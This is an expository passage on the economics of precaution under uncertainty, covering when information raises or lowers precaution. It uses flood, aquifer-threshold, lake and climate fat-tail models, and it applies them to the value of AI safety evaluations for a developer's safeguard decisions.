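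Accident law has a similar calculation for care that people can adjust by degrees. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, consider people who do not know whether an accident would do large or small damage. For each case, they compare the expected cost under the care people would choose without knowing the damage with the expected cost under the care that suits that case. On average, the information lowers expected cost, whether it raises or lowers average care. They stress that people must have the information before they choose their care, because they cannot adjust it afterwards.

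The evaluation is worth most when the developer, deciding without it, would be indifferent between having the safeguard and not having it. This happens at a price of 44, where the evaluation is worth 14. Its value falls as the price moves away from 44, reaching zero at 4 and at 100. CAWCR reports a matching result for weather forecasts, whose relative value peaks when the ratio of cost to loss equals the event's long-run frequency.

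### When less precaution means more harm

The value of information depends on the sum of spending and damage, so it can be positive even when damage rises. The expected remaining damage therefore needs a separate calculation.

| Cost of precaution | Average precaution, blind / informed | Spending, blind / informed | Remaining damage, blind / informed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
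| 50a² | 0.44 / 0.44 | 9.68 / 15.76 | 24.64 / 12.48 | 6.08 |
| −4 ln(1 − a) | 0.91 / 0.68 | 9.59 / 7.61 | 4 / 4 | 1.98 |
| (200/3)a^1.5 | 0.19 / 0.32 | 5.68 / 18.22 | 35.48 / 16.67 | 6.27 |
| On/off at 40 | 1 / 0.25 | 40 / 10 | 0 / 19 | 11 |
| On/off at 60 | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / 15 | 44 / 19 | 10 |

With quadratic costs, average precaution doesn't change, but the remaining damage falls by about half because the town moves its effort from small floods to large ones. With logarithmic costs, the town takes less precaution on average, and expected damage is unchanged. Giving up protection against a damage of 4 lets through 3.6 of extra damage, while slightly more protection against a damage of 100 prevents 5.1. Slightly lower protection against a damage of 36 offsets the difference. With reservoirs, the survey lowers both the average fraction, from 0.55 to 0.46, and the expected remaining damage, from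 8.91 to 7.06.

Harm rises at a price of 40 because the blind developer had already removed all of it. The evaluation can't prevent any more damage, so its only use is to show where the safeguard costs more than the damage it prevents. Harm can also rise when people can adjust the precaution by degrees, if near-complete protection costs little. Suppose removing a fraction a of the damage costs 8(1 − √(1 − a)), so that removing all of it costs only 8. The blind town removes 99% and leaves expected damage of 0.36. With the survey, the town stops paying for protection when the damage would be only 4, and the expected remaining damage rises to 1.26.

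A fall in average precaution is therefore most likely to increase harm when the protection chosen without the evaluation was already close to complete. The money saved still outweighs the extra harm, provided that the decision-maker counts all of the harm. A developer that saves 30 on a safeguard while other people suffer the 19 of damage gains more than society does. If it ignored all damage to others, it would not pay for the safeguard whatever the evaluation found.

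### Evaluations that reveal only part of the answer

The noisy gauge gives one of two equally likely readings, after which the expected damage is either 20 or 68. With quadratic costs, the town removes 20% or 68% of the damage, which again averages 44%. With logarithmic costs, the average is 87%, between 91% with no information and 68% with a full survey. With the cost (200/3)a^1.5, it is 25%, between 19% with no information and 32% with a full survey. In the last two cases, partial information moves average precaution in the same direction as full information, but not as far.

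Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno's *Ex-ante Comparative Statics* (2017) illustrates the quadratic case with a monopolist that doesn't know its production costs. A signal reveals the truth with probability ρ and is otherwise noise. As ρ rises, the monopolist reacts more strongly to both good and bad news, so its output becomes more variable but stays the same on average. The town would react the same way. If ρ were 1/2, readings of 4, 36 and 100 would mean expected damages of 24, 40 and 72, and the town would flood-proof 24%, 40% or 72% of its buildings.

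On/off safeguards do not follow this pattern. At a price of 60, the blind developer leaves the safeguard off. With the gauge, the developer switches it on after every high reading, which is half the time. A high reading can mean either the worst case or damage of 36, and the expected damage of 68 justifies paying 60. With the full survey, the developer can tell these cases apart and leaves the safeguard off when the damage is 36, so it is on only a quarter of the time. Replacing the gauge with the survey therefore raises the expected remaining damage from 10 to 19, although the expected total cost falls from 40 to 34. An on/off response is an extreme case of a response that is neither convex nor concave. In their 2022 paper, Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno show that for any such response, there is a prior and two sources of information for which neither of their rules about the average holds.

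A developer may not need the full survey. The upper-end test shows only whether the size is 10, but at prices of 40 and 60 it leads to the same decisions as the survey, so it has the same value, which is 11 at a price of 40 and 10 at a price of 60. The middle test shows only whether the size is 6. It is worth 2 at a price of 40. At 60 it is worth nothing, because the expected damage is only 52 even after the worse result, which is less than the price.

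These values also assume that the evidence is free and immediate. In illustrative applications, Hagiwara and colleagues found that delay significantly affected the value of toxicity tests, and that a faster test could be worth more even if it reduced uncertainty by less. At a price of 40, the gauge is worth 10 and the survey 11 if neither is delayed. Suppose that the damage and the cost of the safeguard are spread evenly over ten years, and that the developer keeps the safeguard on while waiting. If the survey takes two years, it can improve decisions only in the other eight, so its value falls to 8.8, and a gauge that gives its reading at once is the better choice because it is still worth 10.

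### Tests whose results cannot change the choice

If the safeguard costs 70, the developer leaves it off whether the gauge reads low, with expected damage of 20, or high, with expected damage of 68. Average precaution therefore stays at zero, and the gauge has no value for this decision even though it gives information about the hazard. The full survey would still be worth 7.5, because it can reveal a damage of 100.

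Doctors use the same reasoning when they decide whether to order a test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer, who defined the therapeutic threshold as the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that this threshold splits in two when a test is imperfect. The clinician should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

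In the earlier medical example, a positive test result raised a patient's probability of having the condition from 1% to 16%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 20%, the doctor wouldn't treat that patient whatever the result. Even if the test is free, it can change the decision only if the prior probability is between about 1.3% and 83%. An AI evaluation's error rates similarly limit when it can change a safeguard.

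An evaluation's result can also make no difference because the organisation cannot act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, models a firm that evaluates an AI agent it has already deployed. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation has no value and the firm loses what it paid for it. The evaluation is also worthless if the firm can repair every fault at no cost, because it would then repair everything regardless of the findings. The paper derives these results from its model, and its data do not test them.

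*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers and policymakers specify which decisions depend on an AI evaluation before they build it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators state which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as releasing a model, adding mitigations or increasing monitoring. Before paying for the evaluation, a developer can use such a list to check whether any result would change its safeguards and to estimate how often each change would happen.

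## Hazards that strike beyond an unknown threshold

In the cases so far, damage rises smoothly with the hazard's size. Other losses happen all at once, when an activity passes a threshold. For example, a town that pumps fresh water from a coastal aquifer can lower the water table without harm until, at some depth, seawater breaks in. That depth is the threshold, and the town does not know it. This kind of threshold is a fact about the hazard, unlike the capability thresholds that AI companies set in their own policies, which a later section covers.

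Exposure, x, is how far the town lowers the water table. Each unit of exposure is worth b in extra water. If the town crosses the threshold, seawater does damage L once, no matter how far past it the town goes. The town is the only user of the aquifer, and it chooses x once, so it cannot lower the water table gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble. Later sections drop both restrictions.

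### The condition for stopping

Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold is at most x, so that lowering the water table by x lets the sea in. The town maximises

b·x − L·F(x).

One more unit of exposure brings in b. It also carries a small chance of being the unit that crosses the threshold, and that chance is the density of the threshold at x, written f(x). The town should continue as long as b is larger than L·f(x), and stop where

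b = L·f(x).

If f has a single peak, this equation usually holds at two levels, one on each side of the peak. The lower level is the sensible place to stop, because the risk per unit is rising there. At the upper level, the risk per unit is falling, so a town that has already gone that far would do better to go further.

The precaution in this problem is restraint, which costs b per unit. Its marginal benefit is L if the threshold lies in the unit the town gives up, and zero otherwise. The marginal benefit is therefore a spike when plotted against the threshold's location. A spike is neither convex nor concave, so a narrower estimate of the location can raise or lower the average marginal benefit.

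Uncertainty about a threshold spreads the danger over many steps instead of concentrating it in the one that crosses the threshold. In a numerical example from Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, a blog post for environmental managers, the best guess for a threshold is 0.5. If the manager knows this guess is right, stopping a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a certain disaster. If the manager is very unsure, stopping the same rise lowers the probability of disaster by only 4 percentage points. Uncertainty makes that step less worth preventing, but it also adds risk to earlier steps that would be safe if the threshold were known to be 0.5.

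### How the safety margin changes with uncertainty

Define the safety margin m as the mean threshold minus the chosen exposure. Suppose the town's belief about the threshold is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Its density at the chosen exposure is

f(x) = [1/(σ√(2π))]·e^(−m²/(2σ²)).

Setting L·f(x) equal to b and taking logarithms gives m²/(2σ²) = ln(L/(bσ√(2π))), and therefore

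m = σ√(2 ln(L/(bσ√(2π)))).

A larger σ has two opposite effects in this formula. The σ outside the root widens the margin, because low thresholds become more plausible. The σ inside the logarithm shrinks it, because the same total probability now covers a longer stretch and each unit of restraint avoids less of it. With L = 100 and b = 1, the results are:

| Standard deviation σ | Safety margin | Margin divided by σ | Chance of crossing the threshold |
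|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 20 | 23.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 30 | 22.7 | 0.8 | 23% |

The margin peaks at 24.2, when σ is also 24.2. The two are equal because widening a bell curve raises its density more than one standard deviation from the mean and lowers it nearer the mean. If a town is more than one standard deviation from the mean, extra uncertainty makes its next unit riskier, so it pulls back and the margin widens. If the town is closer than that, extra uncertainty makes the next unit less risky, so it goes further and the margin narrows. The chance of crossing the threshold rises throughout as σ grows, even while the margin is widening.

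Suppose that the mean threshold is 100 and that the pumps can lower the water table by at most 140. Without a limit, the town would always do best to accept the loss and keep pumping, because the loss is fixed at 100 while the benefit keeps growing. At σ = 30, stopping short of the mean threshold by the best margin has an expected net benefit of 54.8, compared with 49.1 for pumping to the limit. At σ = 35, pumping to the limit is better, with 52.7 compared with 51.6. The switch comes near σ = 34, where the town gives up a margin of about 19 to pump to the limit, and the chance of letting in the sea jumps from 29% to 88%.

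Narrowing the estimate from σ = 20 to σ = 10 therefore lowers precaution, since the margin falls from 23.5 to 16.6. But precaution rises when the estimate narrows from σ = 35 to σ = 20, because a town that was pumping to the limit of 140 now stops at 76.5.

How much uncertainty counts as extreme depends on the stakes. The margin peaks when σ is about 0.24 × L/b, so raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 would move the peak to σ = 242. At σ = 30 the margin would then be 68, and narrowing the estimate would lower it. When the loss is very large compared with the benefit of each unit, most plausible values of σ are below the peak, where the margin rises with σ.

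A reader's comment on Pannell Discussions illustrates this situation with a berry picker in fog, who finds more berries near a cliff but dies if she walks over it. She keeps well back from where she thinks the edge is, so locating it to within 100 metres instead of a kilometre gives her another 900 metres of ground to pick.

### When evidence also moves the mean

A real survey would rarely leave the mean threshold at exactly 100. Suppose first that the survey reveals the threshold. At σ = 10, the informed town always stops just short of it, so its average exposure rises from 83.4 to 100. The survey is worth 21.4, of which 16.6 is extra water and 4.8 is expected damage avoided. Average precaution and expected harm both fall, whereas with the on/off safeguard at a price of 40, less precaution meant more damage.

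At σ = 35, the same survey lowers average exposure from 140 to about 103. The informed town usually stops pumping at the threshold, but if the threshold is below 40, it still accepts the loss and pumps to the limit.

A less exact survey might reduce σ from 10 to 5. If measurement error is bell-shaped, σ falls by this amount whatever the survey finds, and the new mean varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 8.7. The town's exposure changes from the old mean minus 16.6 to the new mean minus 10.2. The town therefore lowers the water table further unless the mean falls by more than 6.4, and a fall that large happens in about 23% of cases. If the mean falls from 100 to 95, exposure still rises slightly, from 83.4 to 84.8. A survey can thus justify going further even when it finds the threshold somewhat closer than expected, because it also locates the threshold more precisely.

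Very bad news can lead a town to abandon restraint. Suppose a survey leaves σ at 20 but puts the mean threshold at 74, with the pumps still able to reach 140. A town that stops at the margin gets an exposure of 50.5 and a net benefit of 38.5. A town that pumps to the limit almost certainly lets in the sea but nets 40. Pumping to the limit is better because protecting the aquifer means giving up about 90 units of water to avoid a loss worth 100 that might happen anyway. If the loss were 1,000, the town would respond to the same news by pumping less.

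### Other shapes of belief

With a bell curve, the margin rises and then falls gradually before the town abandons it. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, each step into the range adds the same probability of crossing it, so either every step is worth taking or none is. With L = 100 and b = 1, the town stays at the near edge if the range is narrower than 100 units and pumps to its limit if it is wider. The margin therefore grows in proportion to the spread, up to 50, and then disappears all at once. Diekert describes a similar split in the literature, where uncertainty about a threshold may lead to a "safe minimum standard of conservation" or to less precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the gain from reducing the risk.

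The hump is lower if the belief follows a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. The margin then peaks at about 18, when σ is 26.

Reducing uncertainty about the threshold may also leave the best choice unchanged. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 120, so the town stops at 80. A study then puts a probability of one half on a threshold of exactly 100 and spreads the other half evenly over the old range. The mean stays at 100 and the variance halves, from 133 to 67. But each unit beyond 80 still carries a 1.25% chance of a loss of 100, an expected loss of 1.25, which is more than the 1 it earns, so the town stays at 80. If the study instead put 90% on a threshold of exactly 100, the risk per unit would fall to 0.25% and the town would go almost to 100. Whether a study changes the choice therefore depends on how it changes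 the probability of low thresholds.

### A lake that can switch between two regimes

The town makes one decision about one loss. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, find the same rise and fall when a manager decides again every period and can undo a mistake. Their main example is a lake that receives phosphorus from farms and towns. A fraction B of the lake's stock of phosphorus carries over to the next period, and nature, people and random shocks add more. If the stock passes a threshold X_c, the lake enters a worse regime in which it gains an extra amount r each period, as happens when a lake turns murky and begins to recycle its own phosphorus. If the stock falls back below X_c, the lake returns to the better regime. Each period society gains k for every unit of phosphorus it adds and loses the square of the stock.

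Earlier studies of such lakes relied on numerical approximation, because the sudden jump at the threshold made the problem hard to solve exactly. Brozović and Schlenker let a random shock help decide whether the lake crosses. The probability of crossing then changes smoothly with the amount of phosphorus people add, and they can derive a formula for the best amount. A manager who was sure which regime the lake would be in would aim for a stock of (k/2)(1/δ − B), where δ is the weight on next period's welfare relative to this period's. A manager who is unsure aims below that target by

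½ × (density of a crossing) × (Bkr + 2X_c·r + r²),

provided that the remaining shocks are equally variable in both regimes. The last bracket is the welfare that society loses when the extra phosphorus arrives at the threshold. The formula therefore contains the same product as the town's condition, the size of the loss times the density of crossing.

With parameter values from an earlier lake study, the target stock is 0.68. Under the formula, a manager who knows the threshold is 0.9 aims about 0.03 below that target when the shock's standard deviation is 0.1, 0.13 below when it is 0.4, and 0.08 below when it is 1. Small shocks make a crossing unlikely, and very large ones make it largely a matter of luck, so in both cases restraint does little to prevent one.

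Brozović and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, then make the threshold's location uncertain and find that precaution can again rise and then fall as uncertainty grows. In their illustration, two groups agree that the threshold is expected to lie 0.2 above the target but disagree about how uncertain that estimate is. Less uncertainty would justify more precaution for the group that puts the standard deviation at 0.4, but less precaution for the group that puts it at 0.1. They use this to explain why some regulators want immediate cuts in pollution until scientists know more, while others want no costly cuts until then, even though both groups may share the same goals and the same model of the lake.

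The paper shows that such disagreements can be rational, but it does not test whether real regulators disagree for this reason. The manager in the model also never revises their belief about the threshold, even after years without crossing it, so the model compares more and less certain managers instead of following one manager who learns.

### Why other models of catastrophe disagree

Brozović and Schlenker contrast their result with earlier work in which more uncertainty about a threshold always makes a manager more careful. One of the main sources is Tsur and Zemel's *Endangered aquifers* (2002), which studies groundwater under the threat of events such as seawater intrusion. The planner lowers the water table gradually and knows that every level already reached is safe. The planner compares the gain from pumping a little more with the expected loss, which is the penalty times the hazard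 (the chance that the next unit triggers the event, given that none has so far). Over a range of water levels, the planner keeps the water table where it is because the expected loss from the next unit outweighs the gain, even though pumping more would be worthwhile without the threat. A larger penalty or hazard widens this range.

The apparent conflict arises mostly because "more uncertainty" can mean two things. In this line of work it means a higher hazard, as Brozović and Schlenker point out, and a higher hazard always favours restraint when the penalty is fixed. It can also mean a wider spread around the same mean, which raises the hazard at some levels and lowers it at others. A one-time version of Tsur and Zemel's rule, in which seawater also ends any further lowering of the water table, shows the effect of a wider spread with the coastal town's numbers. The safety margin still rises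 and then falls as σ grows, peaking at about 29 when σ is near 35 and shrinking gradually to zero by about σ = 80.

Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, study a different threat, an irreversible catastrophe that can strike at any time, with a probability that either rises with pollution or stays the same. According to Brozović and Schlenker, Clarke and Reed found that an increase in this risk can lead a planner to take more precaution or less. The reason for less precaution is easiest to see when the planner cannot affect the risk. If a town has a 2% chance each year of permanently losing its aquifer whatever it does, water it saves may never be used, so it should pump more now. The risk acts like an increase in the discount rate. A town that discounts the future at 3% a year would normally value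 a benefit thirty years away at 41% of the same benefit today, but the extra 2% lowers that to 22%.

Whether society can recover from the event also matters. Tsur and Zemel show in *Pollution control in an uncertain environment* that the threat of an irreversible catastrophe may induce more pollution, while the threat of a reversible event induces less under quite general conditions. A fixed clean-up cost doesn't depend on how polluted the environment is, but an event that ends everything destroys the remaining value of the future, which is lower when pollution is higher. Polluting more therefore makes the catastrophe more likely but reduces the loss it would cause, and either effect may be larger.

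Permanent damage does not have to reduce precaution, however. De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, compare a "doomsday" event, which wipes out all future value, with an irreversible regime change, after which each level of pollution does more damage than before. In an example based on the paper's formulas, the discount rate is 5%, 10% of the pollution decays each year, the marginal benefit of the first unit of emissions is 10, and the initial damage coefficient is 0.01. A regime change triples the damage from any given stock. With no threat, the best long-run stock of pollution is 60. A constant 5% yearly chance of the regime change lowers it to 53, while the same chance of doomsday raises it to 67. The planner cannot influence the probability in either case, but a cleaner environment reduces the harm from a regime change, while after doomsday there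 is no later period in which it could help.

If pollution also raises the yearly chance of the regime change, the planner cuts back further. De Zeeuw and Zemel show that when the chance rises steeply enough, the best pollution stock can be lower than the level the planner would choose after the change.

Two threats can also interact. In *Precaution under mixed uncertainty*, pollution decays at a random rate and the damage it does may suddenly jump. Either uncertainty alone calls for more precaution, but their combined effect is less simple. In *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2021) sort the wider literature by what triggers the event, how the system behaves afterwards and what form the damage takes. Anyone claiming that uncertainty raises or lowers precaution against a catastrophe needs to state all three, as well as which probabilities change and whether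 they become more spread out or simply higher.

### When the threshold may already be behind us

A planner deciding how close to go to an unknown threshold usually assumes that it has not been crossed yet. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, argue that the two main kinds of model make opposite assumptions about this. In models with a yearly hazard, the catastrophe is bound to happen eventually. In models with an unknown threshold, the planner would notice a crossing at once, so past exposure must have been safe. Neither assumption fits the Greenland ice sheet, where decades may pass between the warming that makes a collapse inevitable and the collapse itself.

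Liski and Salanié therefore add a random delay between crossing the threshold and suffering the loss. The planner has to estimate the probability that past exposure has already triggered the catastrophe, which they call the legacy of the past. The legacy is larger after a recent, rapid increase in exposure than after an equal increase long ago, because an old crossing would probably have caused the loss by now.

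The effect of a larger legacy depends on which is higher: the exposure at which the planner would stop if every crossing were visible at once, or the exposure the planner would choose if the catastrophe were certain to come. In an epidemic, exposure is the number of people infected and the catastrophe is the collapse of the health system. If the planner puts great weight on economic activity, the level chosen under certain collapse is higher, so a larger legacy leads the planner to tolerate more infections and gain what is possible before the collapse. If the planner puts more weight on lives, the level chosen under certain collapse is lower, because fewer infections would make the collapse less deadly. A larger legacy then leads to a stricter lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes more confident that past infections did not trigger one and relaxes the lockdown,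 eventually letting infections reach or exceed their level when the lockdown began.

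## Extreme losses, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

The coastal town knew that seawater would cost it 100 and was unsure only where the threshold lay. But for some hazards, nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the rarest outcomes of such a hazard can outweigh all the others when people work out what protection is worth. If he is right, most research on the hazard will barely change the best level of precaution, because that research is about likelier outcomes.

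### How limited data leave a fat tail

Weitzman measures the harm from climate change by its effect on consumption, C, which he sets at 1 today. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. He uses a standard formula for this worth, or marginal utility: C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much to people living on half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth of it. As C approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit and utility falls without limit.

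The amount that people would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is proportional to expected marginal utility, the average of C^(−η) over the possible futures. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with mean g and a known standard deviation s. The average is then

e^(−ηg + η²s²/2),

which is finite, because the probability of very low consumption shrinks faster than marginal utility grows.

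In practice, people have to estimate s from limited data. Many values of s fit the data to some extent, so a Bayesian's belief about future consumption is a weighted average of many bell curves, some very wide. The wide curves supply nearly all of the probability far from the mean. The resulting distribution, Student's t, has a fat tail, which means the probability of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially with distance from the mean.

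Suppose the estimate rests on ten observations with a standard deviation of 1, and on a prior that favours no scale for s over any other. Under a bell curve with s = 1, an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13%, as Conte and Kelly (2021) note. Under the t distribution, it is about five times as likely. An outcome more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 67,000 times as likely. With a hundred observations, the ratio at six standard deviations falls to about 16, but at ten standard deviations it is still several million. The tail is still fat with more data, but only for more extreme outcomes.

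Marginal utility rises exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, but the probability in a fat tail of this kind falls only as a power, so expected marginal utility is infinite for any finite number of observations. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He ties this minimum to a number, N, the value of avoiding death, or the end of civilisation, as a multiple of current consumption. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as N does.

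With η = 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that people would give up a share Nq/(1 + Nq) of their consumption to avoid a life-ending catastrophe of probability q. In his example, N is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, so the share is 83%. With the same q, the share is 33% if N is 100, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, and 98% if N is 10,000. He thinks the best anyone can hope for is to get N right to within a factor of ten.

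### Learning about the centre and learning about the tail

Suppose a dam upstream of the river town has a 1% chance of failing and releasing a flood of size 100. Otherwise the flood's size is 2, 6 or 10, with the usual chances. Damage is the square of the flood's size. Protecting a share *a* of the buildings removes that share of the damage and costs 100*a*², so the best share is expected damage divided by 200.

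| What the town knows | Expected damage | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that the dam fails | 143.6 | 0.72 |
| The same, and any ordinary flood will be of size 6 | 135.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.5% chance that the dam fails | 93.8 | 0.47 |
| The dam cannot fail | 44 | 0.22 |

A survey that removes all doubt about ordinary floods lowers the best share of buildings to protect by only four percentage points. An engineer's report that halves the estimated chance of a dam failure lowers that share by 25 points. Both narrow the estimate of the flood's size, but the engineer's report also lowers its expected value. If the engineer had instead found that the chance of failure was 2%, the town would protect every building.

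Weitzman thinks people can most readily learn the middle of a distribution, because ordinary outcomes happen often enough to count. To limit the tail, they usually need other knowledge, such as a physical reason why the worst cannot happen. He contrasts climate change with asteroids, from whose orbits and past collisions astronomers can learn a good deal about the chance of a large impact. He took an average 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming from 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. After adding a rough allowance for gases that warming releases, he assumed a 1% chance of more than 20°C over about two centuries. He called these figures crude, and argued that vagueness about such a probability is a reason to worry more about it.

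### What a cap on losses does

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the assumption that marginal utility has no limit. Zero consumption usually means death, and the value of avoiding death is very large but finite. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so with η = 2 marginal utility is (1 + T)². He compares two beliefs about warming, both with about a 10% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The thin-tailed belief has a mean of 2°C, and the fat-tailed one has a mean of 3°C.

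Pindyck then supposes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. Expected marginal utility determines the benefit of a policy that limits warming, and his formulas give these values:

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin-tailed belief | Fat-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

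If marginal utility stops rising at a cap below about 10°C of warming, the thin-tailed belief justifies more precaution than the fat-tailed one. It puts more probability on warming of 2 or 3°C, and warming beyond the cap counts no more than warming at the cap. When Pindyck gives both beliefs the same 3°C mean, the thin-tailed one justifies more precaution for any cap below about 26°C.

A cap also changes the effect of a narrower estimate. The benefit of precaution rises ever faster up to the cap and is flat beyond it, so a narrower estimate can raise or lower precaution, as with thresholds.

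Weitzman had already written that anyone can remove the infinity with a cap, but that the result is then a large number that depends on where the cap is. The last column of the table shows this dependence. The fat-tailed value keeps growing with the cap, while the thin-tailed one settles at 13. The river town's best level of protection also depends on the largest possible loss. If the worst flood could destroy at most 2,500 of property instead of 10,000, the best share of buildings to protect would fall from 72% to 34%. The town would then gain more from finding out how much it could lose than from another survey of ordinary floods. In a symposium reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) said that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

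Pindyck adds that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't treat each one as if it were the only one. If it would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one of twelve, it can't pay 120% to avoid them all, so it has to spend less on each.

### Tails that no policy can change

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, asks how much a decision changes as the analyst considers rarer and rarer events. A planner deciding how far buildings should stand from an earthquake fault might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then those with at least a 0.1% chance, and so on. Usually the best distance soon stops changing much. Under what he calls strong tail dominance, it would keep growing as rarer earthquakes were included, so there would be no best distance.

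Nordhaus thinks the conditions for this are demanding. Fat tails are not enough. If the probability density of very low consumption falls in proportion to C^k as C approaches zero, expected marginal utility is finite whenever k is greater than η − 1. And if utility fell without bound, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a strike, even one in 10 to the millionth power. He also examined two historical databases of collapses in consumption and found that the tails did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply. Such records are only suggestive about the unprecedented events that worry Weitzman.

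His most useful point for the choice of precaution is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include a policy choice. A tail can dominate expected loss without affecting the best decision if nothing the decision-maker can do changes the worst outcomes. Suppose flood-proofing works against ordinary floods but is useless if the dam fails. The dam still adds 100 to the town's expected damage, but the best share of protected buildings is now 0.99 × 44/200, or about 22%, almost the same as if the dam were sound. Evidence about the dam would then hardly affect the decision on flood-proofing, though it would matter for evacuation plans.

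In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Before a town bases its spending on unlikely, extreme losses, it needs to know how large those losses could be and how much of them the precaution would prevent.

### Risk aversion and two kinds of precaution

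Risk aversion also matters for losses that are far from catastrophic. It strengthens the case for precautions that reliably reduce the size of a loss, but not always for those that reduce its probability or that may fail. Ehrlich and Becker distinguished between reducing a loss's size and reducing its probability in 1972. According to Courbage and colleagues, Ehrlich and Becker found that people who can buy cheaper market insurance do less to reduce the size of their losses, but may do more to make them less likely.

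In 1985, Dionne and Eeckhoudt examined how risk aversion affects precaution. Suppose a household has wealth of 100 and a 50% chance of losing 40. It can pay 5 to reduce the loss by 10. Its expected wealth stays at 80, but its possible outcomes change from 60 and 100 to 65 and 95. A risk-neutral household would be indifferent to this precaution, while a risk-averse one would buy it. The precaution moves money from the better outcome to the worse one, and a more risk-averse household values that transfer more.

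A precaution that reduces the probability of a loss costs money whether or not the loss happens. Suppose the household can pay 4 to cut the probability of losing 40 by 10 percentage points. This again leaves expected wealth unchanged, but if the loss still happens, the household ends up with 56 instead of 60. The table shows what a household with logarithmic utility would do. The household values each gamble at the certain sum it would find equally good.

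| Probability of loss, without / with | Standard deviation of wealth, without / with | Equally good certain sum, without / with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% | 16 / 12 | 90.3 / 91.0 | Buys |
| 55% / 45% | 19.9 / 19.9 | 75.5 / 75.3 | Declines |
| 90% / 80% | 12 / 16 | 63.1 / 62.4 | Declines |

When the loss is nearly certain, making it less likely makes the household's wealth less predictable. For quadratic utility, Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that risk aversion raises this kind of precaution if the initial probability of loss is below one half and lowers it if the probability is above one half.

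The middle row isolates the effect of prudence. The spread is the same with and without the precaution, so a household with quadratic utility would be indifferent. The logarithmic household declines the precaution because it is prudent, meaning its marginal utility is convex in wealth, and it would rather keep the 4 for the bad outcome. Eeckhoudt and Gollier showed in 2005 that when the probability of a loss is around one half, prudent people spend less on reducing it than risk-neutral people do. Their result assumes that the spending and the possible loss fall in the same period. The next section covers decisions spread over time.

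Risk aversion also changes how a narrower estimate of the loss affects dam inspections. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral person chose an inspection level of 0.3 whether the loss was certain to be 6 or might be 2, 6 or 10. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 20 chooses 0.325 before the loss is known and 0.311 after learning that it would be 6. Ruling out a loss of 10 reduces the utility this person expects to lose in a failure, so preventing one is worth less to them.

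If the same person has wealth of only 12, the level of prevention rises instead, from 0.298 to 0.308. A loss of 10 would have left this person with 2 or less, and the money spent on inspections would then have mattered much more. Ruling out that loss makes the spending less of a sacrifice, which outweighs the smaller benefit of preventing a failure. A narrower estimate of the loss can therefore raise or lower a risk-averse person's prevention, even if it has no effect on a risk-neutral person's.

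### Worst-case choices

So far, the decision-maker has had a single probability for each outcome. But people are often unwilling to name one, and many dislike not knowing the probabilities, beyond their dislike of risk. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Weitzman doubts that theories of open-ended catastrophe need it, because ordinary expected utility already gives so much weight to an uncertain tail. When losses are bounded, however, ambiguity aversion can change the decision-maker's choice.

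In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 model, a person considers a set of possible probabilities, judges each action by its expected result under the least favourable one, and picks the best action. Suppose a safeguard costs 15 and would prevent a loss of 100. If the probability of the loss lies between 0% and 20%, the worst-case expected loss is 20, so the person buys the safeguard. If evidence narrows the range to between 8% and 12%, the worst-case expected loss falls to 12 and the person no longer buys it. Someone who minimises expected cost and puts the probability at 10% throughout never buys it.

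Here the evidence lowers precaution even though the middle of the range has not moved and the size of the loss is certain. The curvature of damage does not affect this result. The decision-maker was guarding against the top of the range, which the evidence has ruled out.

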